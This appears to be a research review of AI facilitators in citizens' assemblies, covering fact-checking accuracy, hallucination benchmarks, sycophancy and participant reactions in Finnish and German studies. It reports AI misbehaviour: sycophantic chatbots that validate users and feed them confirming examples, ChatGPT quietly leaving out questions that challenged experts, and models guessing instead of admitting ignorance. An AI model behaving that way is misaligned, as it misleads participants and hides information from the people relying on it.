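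Correcting errors early stops people from building arguments on them, but it takes time. At five minutes each, twelve corrections use up an hour. The facilitator therefore needs to ignore most errors and concentrate on those that could change the group's conclusion. For example, whether 35 or 50 per cent of children miss out on a subsidy may matter less to the group than why they miss out, because a letter could help parents who don't know the subsidy exists.

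Accuracy matters more when the AI interrupts without being asked. A checker that is right nine times out of ten and makes 20 public corrections in an evening will wrongly correct about two people. They may well say less afterwards, so an organiser might reasonably prefer to let some errors pass. Tessler and colleagues warn that an AI assistant could overwhelm participants, disrupt the conversation or lead people to predetermined conclusions. Participants in the ArgumentBot experiments seemed to dislike interruptions even from a bot that only asked questions, which gives some support to the worry about disruption. People might resent being corrected even more, or they might forgive it because correcting an error is obviously useful.

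### Vetted documents or the open web

The AI can look for evidence in a closed set of documents that organisers have approved, or it can search the web. For the lunch debate, the closed set might contain the city's records, the survey, the relevant law and papers from experts on both sides.

A closed set of documents gives everyone the same material, and participants can object to a document before the discussion starts. But whoever chooses the documents influences every later verdict, and no one can foresee every claim. If a participant mentions free lunches in Sweden and the set contains nothing on Sweden, the AI should say it has no evidence. Web search would probably find the Swedish law in seconds, along with campaign pages and outdated news stories. Participants would then have to trust the AI's choice of sources as well as its reading of them.

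In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already checked. Without web search, standard models did poorly, and models that reasoned at length before answering did hardly any better. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's fact-checks were online.

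The researchers then built a system that looked up summaries from PolitiFact and gave them to the LLM. This raised the macro F1 score by 233 per cent on average. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the different verdicts, so a model can't score well just by getting the most common verdict right.

The improvement suggests that the models' main difficulty was finding the right document, but a vetted set would help a citizens' assembly less than this result implies. PolitiFact had already done the checking, so the models mostly had to find and apply its conclusions. No fact-checking organisation is likely to have investigated Northgate's shops or one city's school lunches. For claims like these, a vetted set contains raw material, and the AI has to do the comparison itself.

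Software can do some of these comparisons well. Thinh and colleagues mention Thucy, a system in which several LLM agents query databases. It scored 94.3 per cent on TabFact, a test of claims about tables. But they also cite research that found fully automated systems unreliable on precise numerical claims. The results may differ partly because the test settles some questions in advance. In the lunch example, the system must settle on a definition of "poor" and find the right table before it can calculate anything.

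It makes sense to combine the two methods. The AI could search the approved documents first and go to the web only if they contain nothing relevant. A person would then check any web source before the group sees it. This would be slow for a face-to-face discussion but practical for an online consultation that runs for weeks.

### How often models guess in late 2026

An AI fact-checker needs to recognise when it lacks the answer, and current models vary widely in how well they do this. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent, the lowest in the firm's results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge.

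These figures are easy to misread, because 59 per cent is not the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + unanswered)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Only an expert would know the answers to the questions, such as the heating value of a particular kind of coke to one decimal place. Models are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that not answering is better than being wrong.

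The share of wrong answers also depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon topped the test in October 2026, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones) of 54. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent incorrectly, and gave partial answers or none to the rest.

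If a model with Carbon's knowledge guessed as readily as Astra, it would get about 24 questions in 100 wrong instead of 5; if it guessed only as readily as Argon, it would get about 2 wrong. Astra itself would get somewhat fewer than 24 wrong, because it answers more questions correctly than Carbon does. The Google models ran at a "high" effort setting and Astra at "max", so the comparison is not perfectly even, but the setting seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

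For an organiser, the main limitation is that the test does not allow search. Jackson and colleagues gave models no documents or tools, to measure what they could recall. The current version has a new set of questions, without those that had become too easy, but Artificial Analysis describes the same formula and mentions no change to the rule on tools. An AI facilitator with access to the city's records doesn't need to recall how many children receive subsidised lunches. The figures of 59 per cent for Astra and 4 per cent for Argon don't show how many verdicts either model would invent or get wrong in a discussion.

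The test is still relevant when a search finds nothing, which will happen often in a discussion full of local and personal claims. A model that tends to guess may then give a confident verdict on a claim that no document covers. It may also rely on its memory when it should search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that can identify the limits of their knowledge are better at deciding when to use tools, but their test cannot measure how a model's guessing rate changes once it has tools.

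So there is no single figure for how reliable AI fact-checking is in late 2026. DeVerna and Yan's test is closer to the real task but uses models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably search and reason better. Before using an AI facilitator, an organiser could test it on 100 claims from earlier consultations on the subject, including 20 that the documents can't settle, and count how often the AI gives a verdict on those 20.

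### Is fact-checking really the harder job for AI?

The parity between AI and human fact-checkers in the German survey is puzzling only if AI is worse at checking facts than at summarising and mapping. DeVerna and Yan's results support that assumption for chatbots that answer from memory. In AA-Omniscience's first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

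The assumption is much weaker when the AI has good documents. Checking a claim against the city's records then means reading a text and reporting what it contains on one point, which is close to summarising. It can even be easier, because a summary of 1,000 comments has to balance all of them, while a fact-check may need only one number. Argument mapping looks harder, because software often gets the links between claims wrong, though the scores for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

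Participants can also catch a bad fact-check more easily than a bad summary. Anyone who doubts the figure of 35 per cent can open the records and divide 1,400 by 4,000, but they would have to read the comments to discover that a summary has left out an objection. However, a wrong verdict harms one identifiable person and may discredit everything else that person says, whereas the harm from a clumsy summary is usually spread across more people.

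Whether AI is worse at fact-checking depends mainly on the evidence available to it. An organiser with good records on a narrow question might sensibly have the AI check facts and have people map the arguments. If the discussion ranges widely and the AI has only its memory to draw on, someone else should probably do the checking.

### What people rely on when AI checks a claim

In a 2024 experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*). ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did.

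When the AI called a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false headline, they believed the headline more. Distrust of the AI can't easily explain this, since people who ignored the AI would not have been misled. Participants seem to have taken "I'm not sure" as mild support for the headline, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI facilitators to admit uncertainty.

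The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used an early version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. The human and AI fact-checks also differed in content, which may explain the advantage of the human ones. To measure trust in humans and AI separately from the quality of their fact-checks, researchers would have to show people the same verdict and reasons with either a human or an AI label. The German survey varied only the label, but its respondents saw no fact-checks.

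A more recent study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), examined what people do when they can inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdict. In the study, 208 crowdworkers each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict, how certain it was, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw neither.

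Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right, was certain, or gave an explanation. People given an explanation used the evidence less, but they went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

The new experiment's format probably encouraged this, because the evidence was one click away in the same window. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the AI's answers linked to outside sources, and participants clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. An organiser who wants participants to check the AI should therefore show the relevant passage beside the verdict instead of linking to a long report.

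Before the main experiment, five people tried the task while thinking aloud. The researchers first asked them whether each claim was true, and noticed that people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. They changed the question partly to make participants engage with the AI's verdict. The main results therefore don't show how much people would use the verdict unprompted, and the trial suggests that some would be content without it. In a discussion, people might mostly want an AI fact-checker to find the right two documents.

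People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. The study does not show that distrust made people check the evidence, but the pattern is a concern because an explanation comes from the same system as the verdict and may repeat its mistake. It also gives organisers a reason to include some AI sceptics, who may be the first to notice when the evidence doesn't support the verdict.

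The researchers hid where the evidence came from, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. In a real discussion the source would be visible, and some people would judge the evidence by who published it. People in a discussion would also be checking claims that they or their neighbours had made, which may make them less open to the evidence than crowdworkers with nothing at stake.

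Thinh and colleagues watched 22 people check the statistics in an article with FYI, a browser extension the team had designed. Readers could ask for an automatic verdict, question a chatbot, look through the data in a table or draw a chart. Some began with the AI and confirmed its answer by hand, some began by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and others used both side by side. Readers checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts.

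Their trust in the AI rose when several tools agreed and fell when its answers were inconsistent. This is sensible up to a point, because if the chatbot misreads a column and the chart doesn't, the disagreement reveals the mistake. But all the tools used the same dataset, so they could agree and still be wrong. If the city's list of entitled children leaves out families who never registered for any benefit, the verdict, the table and the chart will all understate how many children miss out.

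### Bias that only one side sees

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or the evidence is thin. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some researchers measure it by testing whether a chatbot accepts false statements, and others by testing whether it supports users' political views or takes their side in personal conflicts.

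People often miss this bias when it favours them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots either validated people's views or disagreed with them. The chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions, but participants thought only the disagreeable one was biased. The agreeable chatbot also made their attitudes more extreme and more certain.

A comment from a participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) suggests one reason, which is that people who believe they are right take agreement as a sign of accuracy. The researchers had designed his chatbot to adapt its position to his, but he thought it agreed with him because he "was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Not everyone was fooled, and some participants complained that a chatbot that always agreed would not make them think.

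An agreeable AI can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked people to discover a rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. Of those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences that fitted it. The ordinary chatbot tended to give examples that matched what people already believed, so they rarely saw anything that might change their minds. A fact-checker could mislead a supporter of free school lunches in the same way, by mentioning only the schools where many parents are too embarrassed to apply.

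This makes private AI assistants risky in a deliberation. If each participant asks one about school lunches before the meeting, the assistant may encourage supporters to believe that shame is the main problem and opponents to believe that shame hardly matters. Satisfaction surveys would not reveal the problem, because everyone could rate the assistant as fair and still arrive with conflicting beliefs about the facts.

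One public verdict cannot agree with both sides, so everyone in the group at least gets the same information. But if the experiments with chatbots carry over to fact-checks, people will be more likely to think a verdict is biased when it contradicts them. Suppose the facilitator correctly checks ten claims in an evening, five from each side, and finds that supporters of free lunches got one wrong and opponents got four wrong. Eight of the ten verdicts then went against the opponents, because four of their own claims were rejected and four of the supporters' claims were confirmed. Only two verdicts went against the supporters.

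The opponents have some reason to be suspicious, since a biased checker could produce the same record. The supporters would have less reason to look closely and might miss a real bias in their favour. The facilitator could make its record look more balanced only by checking fewer of the opponents' claims or by getting some verdicts wrong. Average ratings of its fairness would depend on how many people from each side took part, so an organiser should look at the two sides' ratings separately.

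Showing the evidence may help, because a fact-checker can point to a document that both sides accepted beforehand, whereas the chatbots in these experiments argued for a position. Letting each side choose claims to check would also make it harder to accuse the AI of singling out one side.

Tessler and colleagues suggest another approach, modelled on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to one another's posts. Participants would challenge claims in a side discussion, where AI would help them find sources and combine their objections into a note. The main group would see only notes with broad support. A note endorsed by people on both sides would be much harder to dismiss as biased. However, if the opponents rejected the four notes about their own mistakes, those mistakes would go uncorrected. Organisers could instead show the group disputed notes, marked as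 such, along with the evidence, so that people could at least read the records for themselves.

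## What people think after seeing or using an AI facilitator

Respondents to the German survey judged only descriptions. In other studies, people read a facilitator's messages, spent an hour in a chat with one, or took part for weeks in an assembly that used AI. This experience seems to make people more comfortable with AI facilitation, but not to raise their opinion of its work. Almost all of these participants had agreed to join a discussion or study, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of people who would refuse.

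### One message with two labels

In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project whose collaborators include Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, people read heated online arguments that an LLM had written, including one about whether companies or consumers should do more for the environment. A facilitator's message followed each argument. Everyone saw the same wording, but the facilitator was labelled as either AI or human. Participants then rated the facilitator's legitimacy, fairness, effectiveness, warmth and competence, and how willing they were to engage with it.

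They had agreed to answer a survey but not to join a discussion, and they knew from the label whether the facilitator was AI. The design resembles the German survey in both respects, but these respondents did not have to imagine what the AI would write.

Participants rated the AI lower on both warmth and competence. The lower competence rating surprised the researchers, who had thought people might see AI as cold but capable. It is also hard to justify, since the "AI" and the "human" had written the same words. The researchers conclude that people doubt AI's social judgement particularly in emotionally charged settings. That may be right, but all the conversations were high in conflict, and the study would need to compare them with calm ones to show that the setting matters.

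People also preferred some kinds of message to others. Of the ten kinds tested, they favoured those that acknowledged feelings, built bridges between the two sides or invited each side to see the other's perspective. Messages about what other people do or what the community expects did worst. An organiser can choose which kind to use, but hiding the label would be dishonest.

People who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were substantially less averse to it than people who had not. The researchers take this as a sign that direct experience changes attitudes, but reading a message addressed to two fictional users is very limited experience. The interpretation also depends on what counts as exposure. If it means being randomly assigned to see the AI label, seeing the label probably reduced the aversion. But if it includes having met AI facilitators elsewhere, the people who had done so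 may have liked AI more to begin with.

The researchers have not published the sample size or any effect sizes, so the penalty could be trivial or large. They are still running a follow-up in which two people who disagree discuss the issue live. An AI facilitator steps in when it detects, for example, frustration or two people repeating themselves, then waits at least eight messages before stepping in again. A second AI program invites the quieter person to speak. This study should show whether the label still matters when people rate a facilitator that is talking to them.

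### When people think the AI is a person

An older experiment suggests that people who don't know whether their mediator is automated tend to assume it is human. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), pairs of people from opposite sides of a political conflict worked remotely with either an automated mediator or an expert human one. At the end, the researchers asked them which kind they thought they had worked with. Of the 48 people with the automated mediator, 36 thought it was a person, as did 42 of the 48 with the human mediator.

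Whether people thought they had dealt with a computer made no detectable difference to their attitudes or satisfaction. Only 18 people thought so, however, so this is weak evidence that labels don't matter. By a rough calculation, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation, and the German label effects were less than a quarter of one. The system also predates modern LLMs.

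### An hour in a chat with an AI facilitator

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) recruited 894 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put them in text chats of three people and one AI facilitator. The researchers told participants before the first task that an AI facilitator would join. Each group discussed a policy question, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity for a donation. Participants received 15 dollars for about an hour, plus bonuses.

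The 432 people in the first study had a facilitator that followed instructions written by the researchers. An LLM then read transcripts and feedback from those sessions and wrote a rulebook, which it revised repeatedly using another LLM's verdicts. The final 53 rules included staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly and asking one person one question at a time. The other 462 people had a facilitator that followed this rulebook.

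Before the tasks, participants rated on a five-point scale whether an AI facilitator would make the discussion more productive, whether they would be comfortable with one, and whether they were willing to have one. After each task, they rated how productive, comfortable and satisfied they had been. The table shows how much higher or lower the later ratings were than the earlier ones.

| Change from expectation to experience | Researchers' instructions | AI's own rulebook |
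|---|---|---|
| Productivity | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Satisfaction, compared with willingness | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Comfort | +0.22 | +0.28 |

People found the AI a little more comfortable to deal with than they had expected, but no more productive. Expectations were already high, at 4.10 out of 5 in the first study and 3.93 in the second, which left little room for improvement.

Opinions after a session can largely reflect opinions before it. Averaged over the three questions, these figures imply later ratings of about 4.2 in the first study and 4.0 in the second, a gap almost the same as the gap in expectations. An organiser who compared only the later ratings might conclude that the second facilitator was worse, when its participants had simply expected less.

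Liu and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings. People who had the first facilitator often found it rushed and pushy, and thought it struggled to "read the room". Several complained that it followed up with only one or two members of the group. People praised the second facilitator for its patience, its neutrality and the space it left them. It wrote 29 per cent fewer words than the first, and participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on the five-point scale, down from 1.60).

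The reported complaints are about what the facilitator did, and most could apply to a human facilitator. In the German survey, by contrast, many unwilling people gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason. Experience may give people more specific things to complain about. People who object to AI in general may also be less likely to sign up for studies like this one.

The two facilitators worked with different people at different times, so some of the difference in friction could be due to the participants. According to the study's introduction, the second facilitator also made people feel more heard, but the rise from 4.35 to 4.40 is well within what chance would produce. The study had no groups with a human facilitator or without a facilitator, so the high ratings do not show that AI improved the discussions. Three people choosing a charity may not need a facilitator. In their review of earlier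 live studies, Liu and colleagues report that people widely prefer to have an LLM facilitator, although it rarely improves agreement and doesn't make participation more equal.

### A weekend with an automated moderator

Finland's Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 randomly assigned people to automated or human moderation and compared the two. The organisers invited 30,000 people chosen by lot and selected 671 of the volunteers, who each received 200 euros for a weekend. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, which sought to allow a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms, legalise cannabis, make fuel cheaper and abolish a tax on diesel vehicles. Jäske (2024) reports in *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, a presentation of preliminary results, that 237 people discussed online with an automated moderator, 234 online with human moderators and 200 face to face with human moderators.

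The automated moderator was probably the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Stanford University was a partner in the project, and the platform's developers James Fishkin and Alice Siu are among the co-authors of Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an early summary of the experiment. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* explains what the platform does in a video discussion of about ten people:

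- It runs a queue and gives each speaker 45 seconds.
- It nudges people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil.
- It takes the group through the proposals and the main points for and against each.
- It polls the group on whether it has discussed a proposal enough.
- It helps the group to choose two questions for the experts.

None of this requires an LLM, and the descriptions of the platform and of the Finnish event do not mention one. The platform ran a large American deliberation in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its designers call it "AI-assisted" because it leaves the important decisions to the group. The Finnish results are therefore about software that manages turns and agendas, and are a poor guide to how people would react to an LLM that summarises their views or comments on their arguments.

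In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Grönlund and Herne report that people learned in all three settings and that their opinions moved in the same direction, by only slightly different amounts. They conclude that the setting did not affect the outcome. The preliminary averages, on a scale from 0 to 10, support that conclusion better for drugs than for fuel.

| Average support, before and after | Online, automated | Online, human | Face to face, human |
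|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of drug consumption rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| Legal cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| Cheaper fuel | 7.5 to 7.1 | 7.3 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 5.2 |
| No diesel vehicle tax | 6.2 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 5.0 | 6.0 to 4.2 |

Support for cheaper fuel fell by 0.4 points with the automated moderator, compared with 1.4 online with human moderators and 1.8 face to face. Jäske notes that fuel taxation was a technical topic and harder to discuss than drugs, so human moderators may have helped more because people needed more help, though this is only a guess. A larger change of opinion is also not necessarily a better one. Scores on a knowledge test with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.31 to 0.51 with the automated moderator and from 0.32 to 0.58 online with human moderators.

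Participants' opinions of the moderation differed more clearly. Those with the automated moderator were the least satisfied and the least likely to feel that they had been heard, had played an important role or had dared to say what they thought. They also rated the moderation as the least even-handed, although the software gave everyone 45 seconds and so treated people more equally than most human moderators would. People may judge even-handedness partly by whether a moderator seems to notice them.

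Despite these differences, more than 90 per cent of all participants were satisfied with the event, and people in every setting found the discussions fair and constructive on the whole. But the organisers overstated how similar the experience was across settings in one public statement. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, a news item from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, quotes Kimmo Grönlund, a professor at Åbo Akademi University, as saying that the setting did not seem to affect participants' experience significantly. Jäske's preliminary results include statistically significant differences in participants' experience between settings.

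*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports more favorable results, with participants rating the platform at least as highly as people in other projects rated human moderators. The Finnish experiment is more reliable, because that comparison is between different events, with different people and topics. But the Finnish experiment cannot separate the effect of having no human moderator from the effects of the platform's other features. Some people may have disliked the strict 45-second limit, for example, which a human moderator could also impose. All the participants had agreed to come before the lottery assigned them to a setting, and those in the automated groups almost certainly noticed that no human was moderating.

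### ChatGPT in a citizens' assembly

The University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute invited 8,000 people, chosen by lot, to a Finnish assembly on household energy use in January and February 2025. Just over 50 took part in the six days of meetings. Jäske, Leino and colleagues (2025), in *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena*, describe how they used ChatGPT-4o to shorten background material, condense participants' questions for experts, summarise 27 factual claims and sort more than 120 draft recommendations. They told participants about the AI at the first meeting. Human moderators ran the small groups.

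The most visible use of ChatGPT was to prepare questions for the experts. At the first meeting, it reduced the questions from all the groups to nine. At the second, the groups wrote and chose their own questions without it. At the third, it again condensed everyone's questions on one topic. On the other topic, each moderator had it reduce the group's list to two questions, which the group could put in order but not edit. Participants rated the questions from 0 to 10.

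| Rating of the questions | First meeting, AI | Second meeting, participants | Third meeting, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 7.04 | 7.69 | 5.87 |
| Relevant | 7.82 | 6.55 | 5.85 |
| Useful | 7.90 | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| Clear | 8.24 | 5.41 | 4.72 |

The AI's first set of questions scored higher than the participants' own on everything except variety, so the last two columns don't show that people generally prefer their own questions. The topics also changed. Jäske and colleagues suggest that general questions suited an introduction to the energy system but were too vague for narrower topics such as energy poverty. People may also have been disappointed to go back to the AI's questions after a day of writing their own.

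The ban on editing probably made matters worse. Moderators reported that ChatGPT gave almost every group the same questions and that participants wanted to change them. The moderators' rating of the questions' variety fell from 7.9 at the first meeting to 2.6 at the third. Participants called the AI's questions too general, too similar and too "nice".

The organisers noticed a more serious problem with the first set of questions. ChatGPT had left out those that challenged the experts' main message, such as whether Finland has to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. It had also dropped questions that began with "why". After the second meeting, by contrast, experts told the organisers that the participants' own questions had put them in a difficult position. Participants had rated the first set highly even though the most critical questions were missing. Each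 person could remember their own group's questions, but only the organisers could see everything the AI had removed.

Opinions of the AI rose and fell with its performance. On a scale from 0 (harmful) to 10 (useful), participants rated its use in the discussions at an average of 6.86 after the first meeting, 5.82 after the third and 6.71 at the end. Ratings from the moderators, who had to operate the AI and deal with the complaints, changed much more, from 8.2 to 3.6 and then to 6.1. At the end, both groups' answers were close to the midpoint on whether deliberations should use more or less AI.

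The recovery came after participants regained control over the text. They edited the AI's summary of the facts and voted on which facts to keep, and a later fact-check found only one that needed correction. For the recommendations, the AI only sorted the drafts by theme, and the participants combined, rewrote and voted on them. They approved the final statement unanimously. The assembly did not test whether this control caused the recovery, but an organiser could easily provide it by letting people edit whatever the AI makes from their words. This takes time, and Jäske and colleagues admit that they allowed too little.

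One moderator speculated that people might take less care over their texts if they thought of them as raw material for an AI. No participant said so, though a satisfaction survey would be unlikely to detect such an effect.

### Three months too early for results

Two newer studies should eventually add a good deal, but no results from either seem to have been published.

*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment planned for spring 2026, in which about 400 university students would discuss the use of AI in higher education. Some groups would use AI to learn about the topic, some to bring different viewpoints together, some for both and some for neither. The groups without AI would fix the main weakness of the energy assembly, which had no such comparison group. The experiment could also show whether people accept AI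 more readily as a source of information than as an editor of their views.

With about 200 students on each side of a comparison, the Turku experiment can reliably detect differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, but it will be less precise than that because students talk to one another. The penalty found in Germany was smaller, so the experiment could miss one of that size. The ratings may also be hard to interpret because the students are discussing whether universities should use AI, and an AI tool that performs badly is itself evidence on that question.

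The other study took place in a mid-sized town in western Germany, where a mini-public discussed how to encourage democratic participation. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that participants could use whenever they liked. It answered their questions from a database of the information their experts had provided. According to the University of Wuppertal, it was built partly because not everyone dares to ask a question in front of an audience.

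Blank used observation, three surveys and interviews to study how participants reacted to the chatbot. Participants could choose whether to use it, and those who did probably already liked AI more than those who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would make the chatbot look better than it is. The interviews may be more useful, particularly with people who tried it once and stopped or who never tried it.

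### People get used to AI faster than they are impressed by it

The energy assembly also measured participants' general attitudes to AI before the first meeting and after the last, using twelve questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Fear of AI changed the most by far, falling by 1.23 points. Participants also became somewhat more interested in AI's development and felt more positive emotions about it. Their views on whether AI does more harm than good, makes the world better or solves the world's problems hardly changed.

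Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the chats they studied. People felt more comfortable than expected, but the chats were no more productive than expected. In the label experiment, exposure was also associated with less aversion, although people still rated the AI as less competent than a human who used the same words. The three studies measured different things, and the energy assembly had no control group, so something else could have caused the fall in fear. But it makes sense that an AI facilitator would seem less strange after a few hours, while its usefulness would still depend on what it did.

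On eleven of the twelve questions in the energy assembly, participants' answers were more spread out at the end than at the beginning. Some participants may have become more favourable to AI while others became less so. An organiser who reports only that the average improved could miss a growing group of opponents.

People who had already joined a discussion endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements when they knew that AI was involved, and knowing this did not make them react worse to ArgumentBot. Familiarity may also explain these results, or the people most likely to object may not have joined the discussions.

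### What volunteers can't tell an organiser

Suppose that 100 people would accept an invitation to an assembly with human facilitators, but 15 of them decline when they read that AI will do the job. The 85 who come rate the AI 7 out of 10. If the other 15 would have got used to it and given it the same rating, the average for all 100 would have been 7. If they would have hated it and given it 2, the average would have been 6.25. The organiser's survey shows a 7 in both cases. (The numbers are invented, but the share who decline is close to the fall in interest in the German survey.)

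The Citizens' Parliament assigned volunteers to AI or human facilitators at random. This allows a fair comparison among those who came, but it gives no information about people who had already declined. Having more volunteers would not solve this problem either.

The people in the GUIDE chats seem unusually favourable to AI. Their willingness and other expectations averaged about three-quarters of the way up the scale before they used the facilitator, while interest among the German respondents was near the middle. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

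The AI probably put fewer sceptics off attending the energy assembly, because participants had already agreed to come when the organisers told them about it. Their attitudes to AI ranged from one end of the scale to the other. The published averages don't show whether those who began as sceptics became more favourable, or whether they rated the AI's questions differently from everyone else. The researchers could still check this, although with only about 50 people any result would be tentative. A larger limitation is that only 186 of the 8,000 people invited to the assembly volunteered.

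A more direct approach would be to find people who say in a survey that they would refuse a session with an AI facilitator, and pay them enough to attend one. Some would still refuse, and those who came for the money might behave differently from ordinary participants, but the ratings would at least come from people who had objected to the AI beforehand. Assigning half of them to a human facilitator would show how much of their reaction was to the AI and how much was to the discussion itself.

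## Why public acceptance and expert assessment differ

The German respondents marked AI down for summarising and argument mapping, tasks for which experts are said to favour it. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch took the experts' view from published work, and in one passage they cite four works that they say identify these tasks as promising for AI. One is the article on the Habermas Machine, written by the people who built it. Another is an essay by the political scientist Daniel Berliner, *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, whose title suggests scepticism. This section therefore checks how far experts and the public disagree before asking why.

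### What experts have rated

No survey seems to have asked experts and the public about the same deliberation tasks. The closest are two surveys about AI in general.

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them living in Germany, about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

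| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Good or bad overall | −4 | −20 |

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that experts give less weight to risk when they judge whether a development is good. Each extra point of perceived risk goes with a drop of 0.36 points in the public's overall rating, but only 0.20 in the experts'. This hardly explains the gap in the bottom row, however. If we put the public's average risk and usefulness ratings into the experts' formula, we get about −20, the same as the public's own rating. If we put the experts' averages into the public's formula, we get about 0, slightly better than the experts' own rating. Experts are more favourable because they see less risk and more use in AI, not because they weigh the two differently. (Some people may report more risk because they already dislike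 AI, so the calculation does not show what causes what.)

The other survey, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, where 73 per cent of experts and 23 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. It almost disappeared on elections, where the figures were 11 and 9 per cent, and experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections.

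Experts' answers about elections show that people can be enthusiastic about AI in general but gloomy about its role in politics. However, an expert asked about elections is probably thinking of fake videos rather than summaries of comments, so these answers aren't evidence that experts are wary of AI in deliberation.

The gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Of the 119 researchers in the German survey, 93 were men, and in the Pew survey 63 per cent of male experts but 36 per cent of female experts were positive about AI's effect on the country. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public (22 per cent), so gender explains only part of the gap. A bigger problem is that AI experts may know little about running a citizens' assembly.

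### Experts disagree with each other too

Enríquez and colleagues make the optimistic case that AI could support deliberation at a scale human staff could not manage. They want it to prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, cluster and summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussion civil among tens of thousands of simultaneous participants. They prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people have already written to AI that writes its own consensus statement, which they argue risks replacing deliberation.

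They also say that the studies so far show success only "in carefully designed settings", and that dependable performance in everyday use has yet to be shown. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, is less cautious, writing that LLMs can analyse thousands of detailed responses "with both depth and precision", preserve nuance that was previously lost, and map agreement and disagreement.

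The sceptics' main objections would hold even if AI summarised well. Berliner argues that politicians often ignore what people want, and only partly because they misunderstand it. The Bundestag had the nutrition assembly's nine recommendations in writing, and better summaries would hardly have changed what happened to them. Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, objects to the premise that democracy is an information system. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on improving democracy with AI for making strong assumptions about how democracy works, often without stating them.

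Other sceptics worry that an AI mediator could weaken participants' sense of voice and recognition. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch draw this concern from Alnemr's *Emancipation Cannot Be Programmed* (2020) and from work by Lazar and Manuali. Enríquez and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali in support of their own position, reporting that the two want LLMs kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions but think they can strengthen informal public debate. A citizens' assembly falls between these categories, because a parliament may set it up, as the Bundestag did, and then be free to ignore it. Someone who accepts the distinction could therefore argue for or against AI summaries in an assembly.

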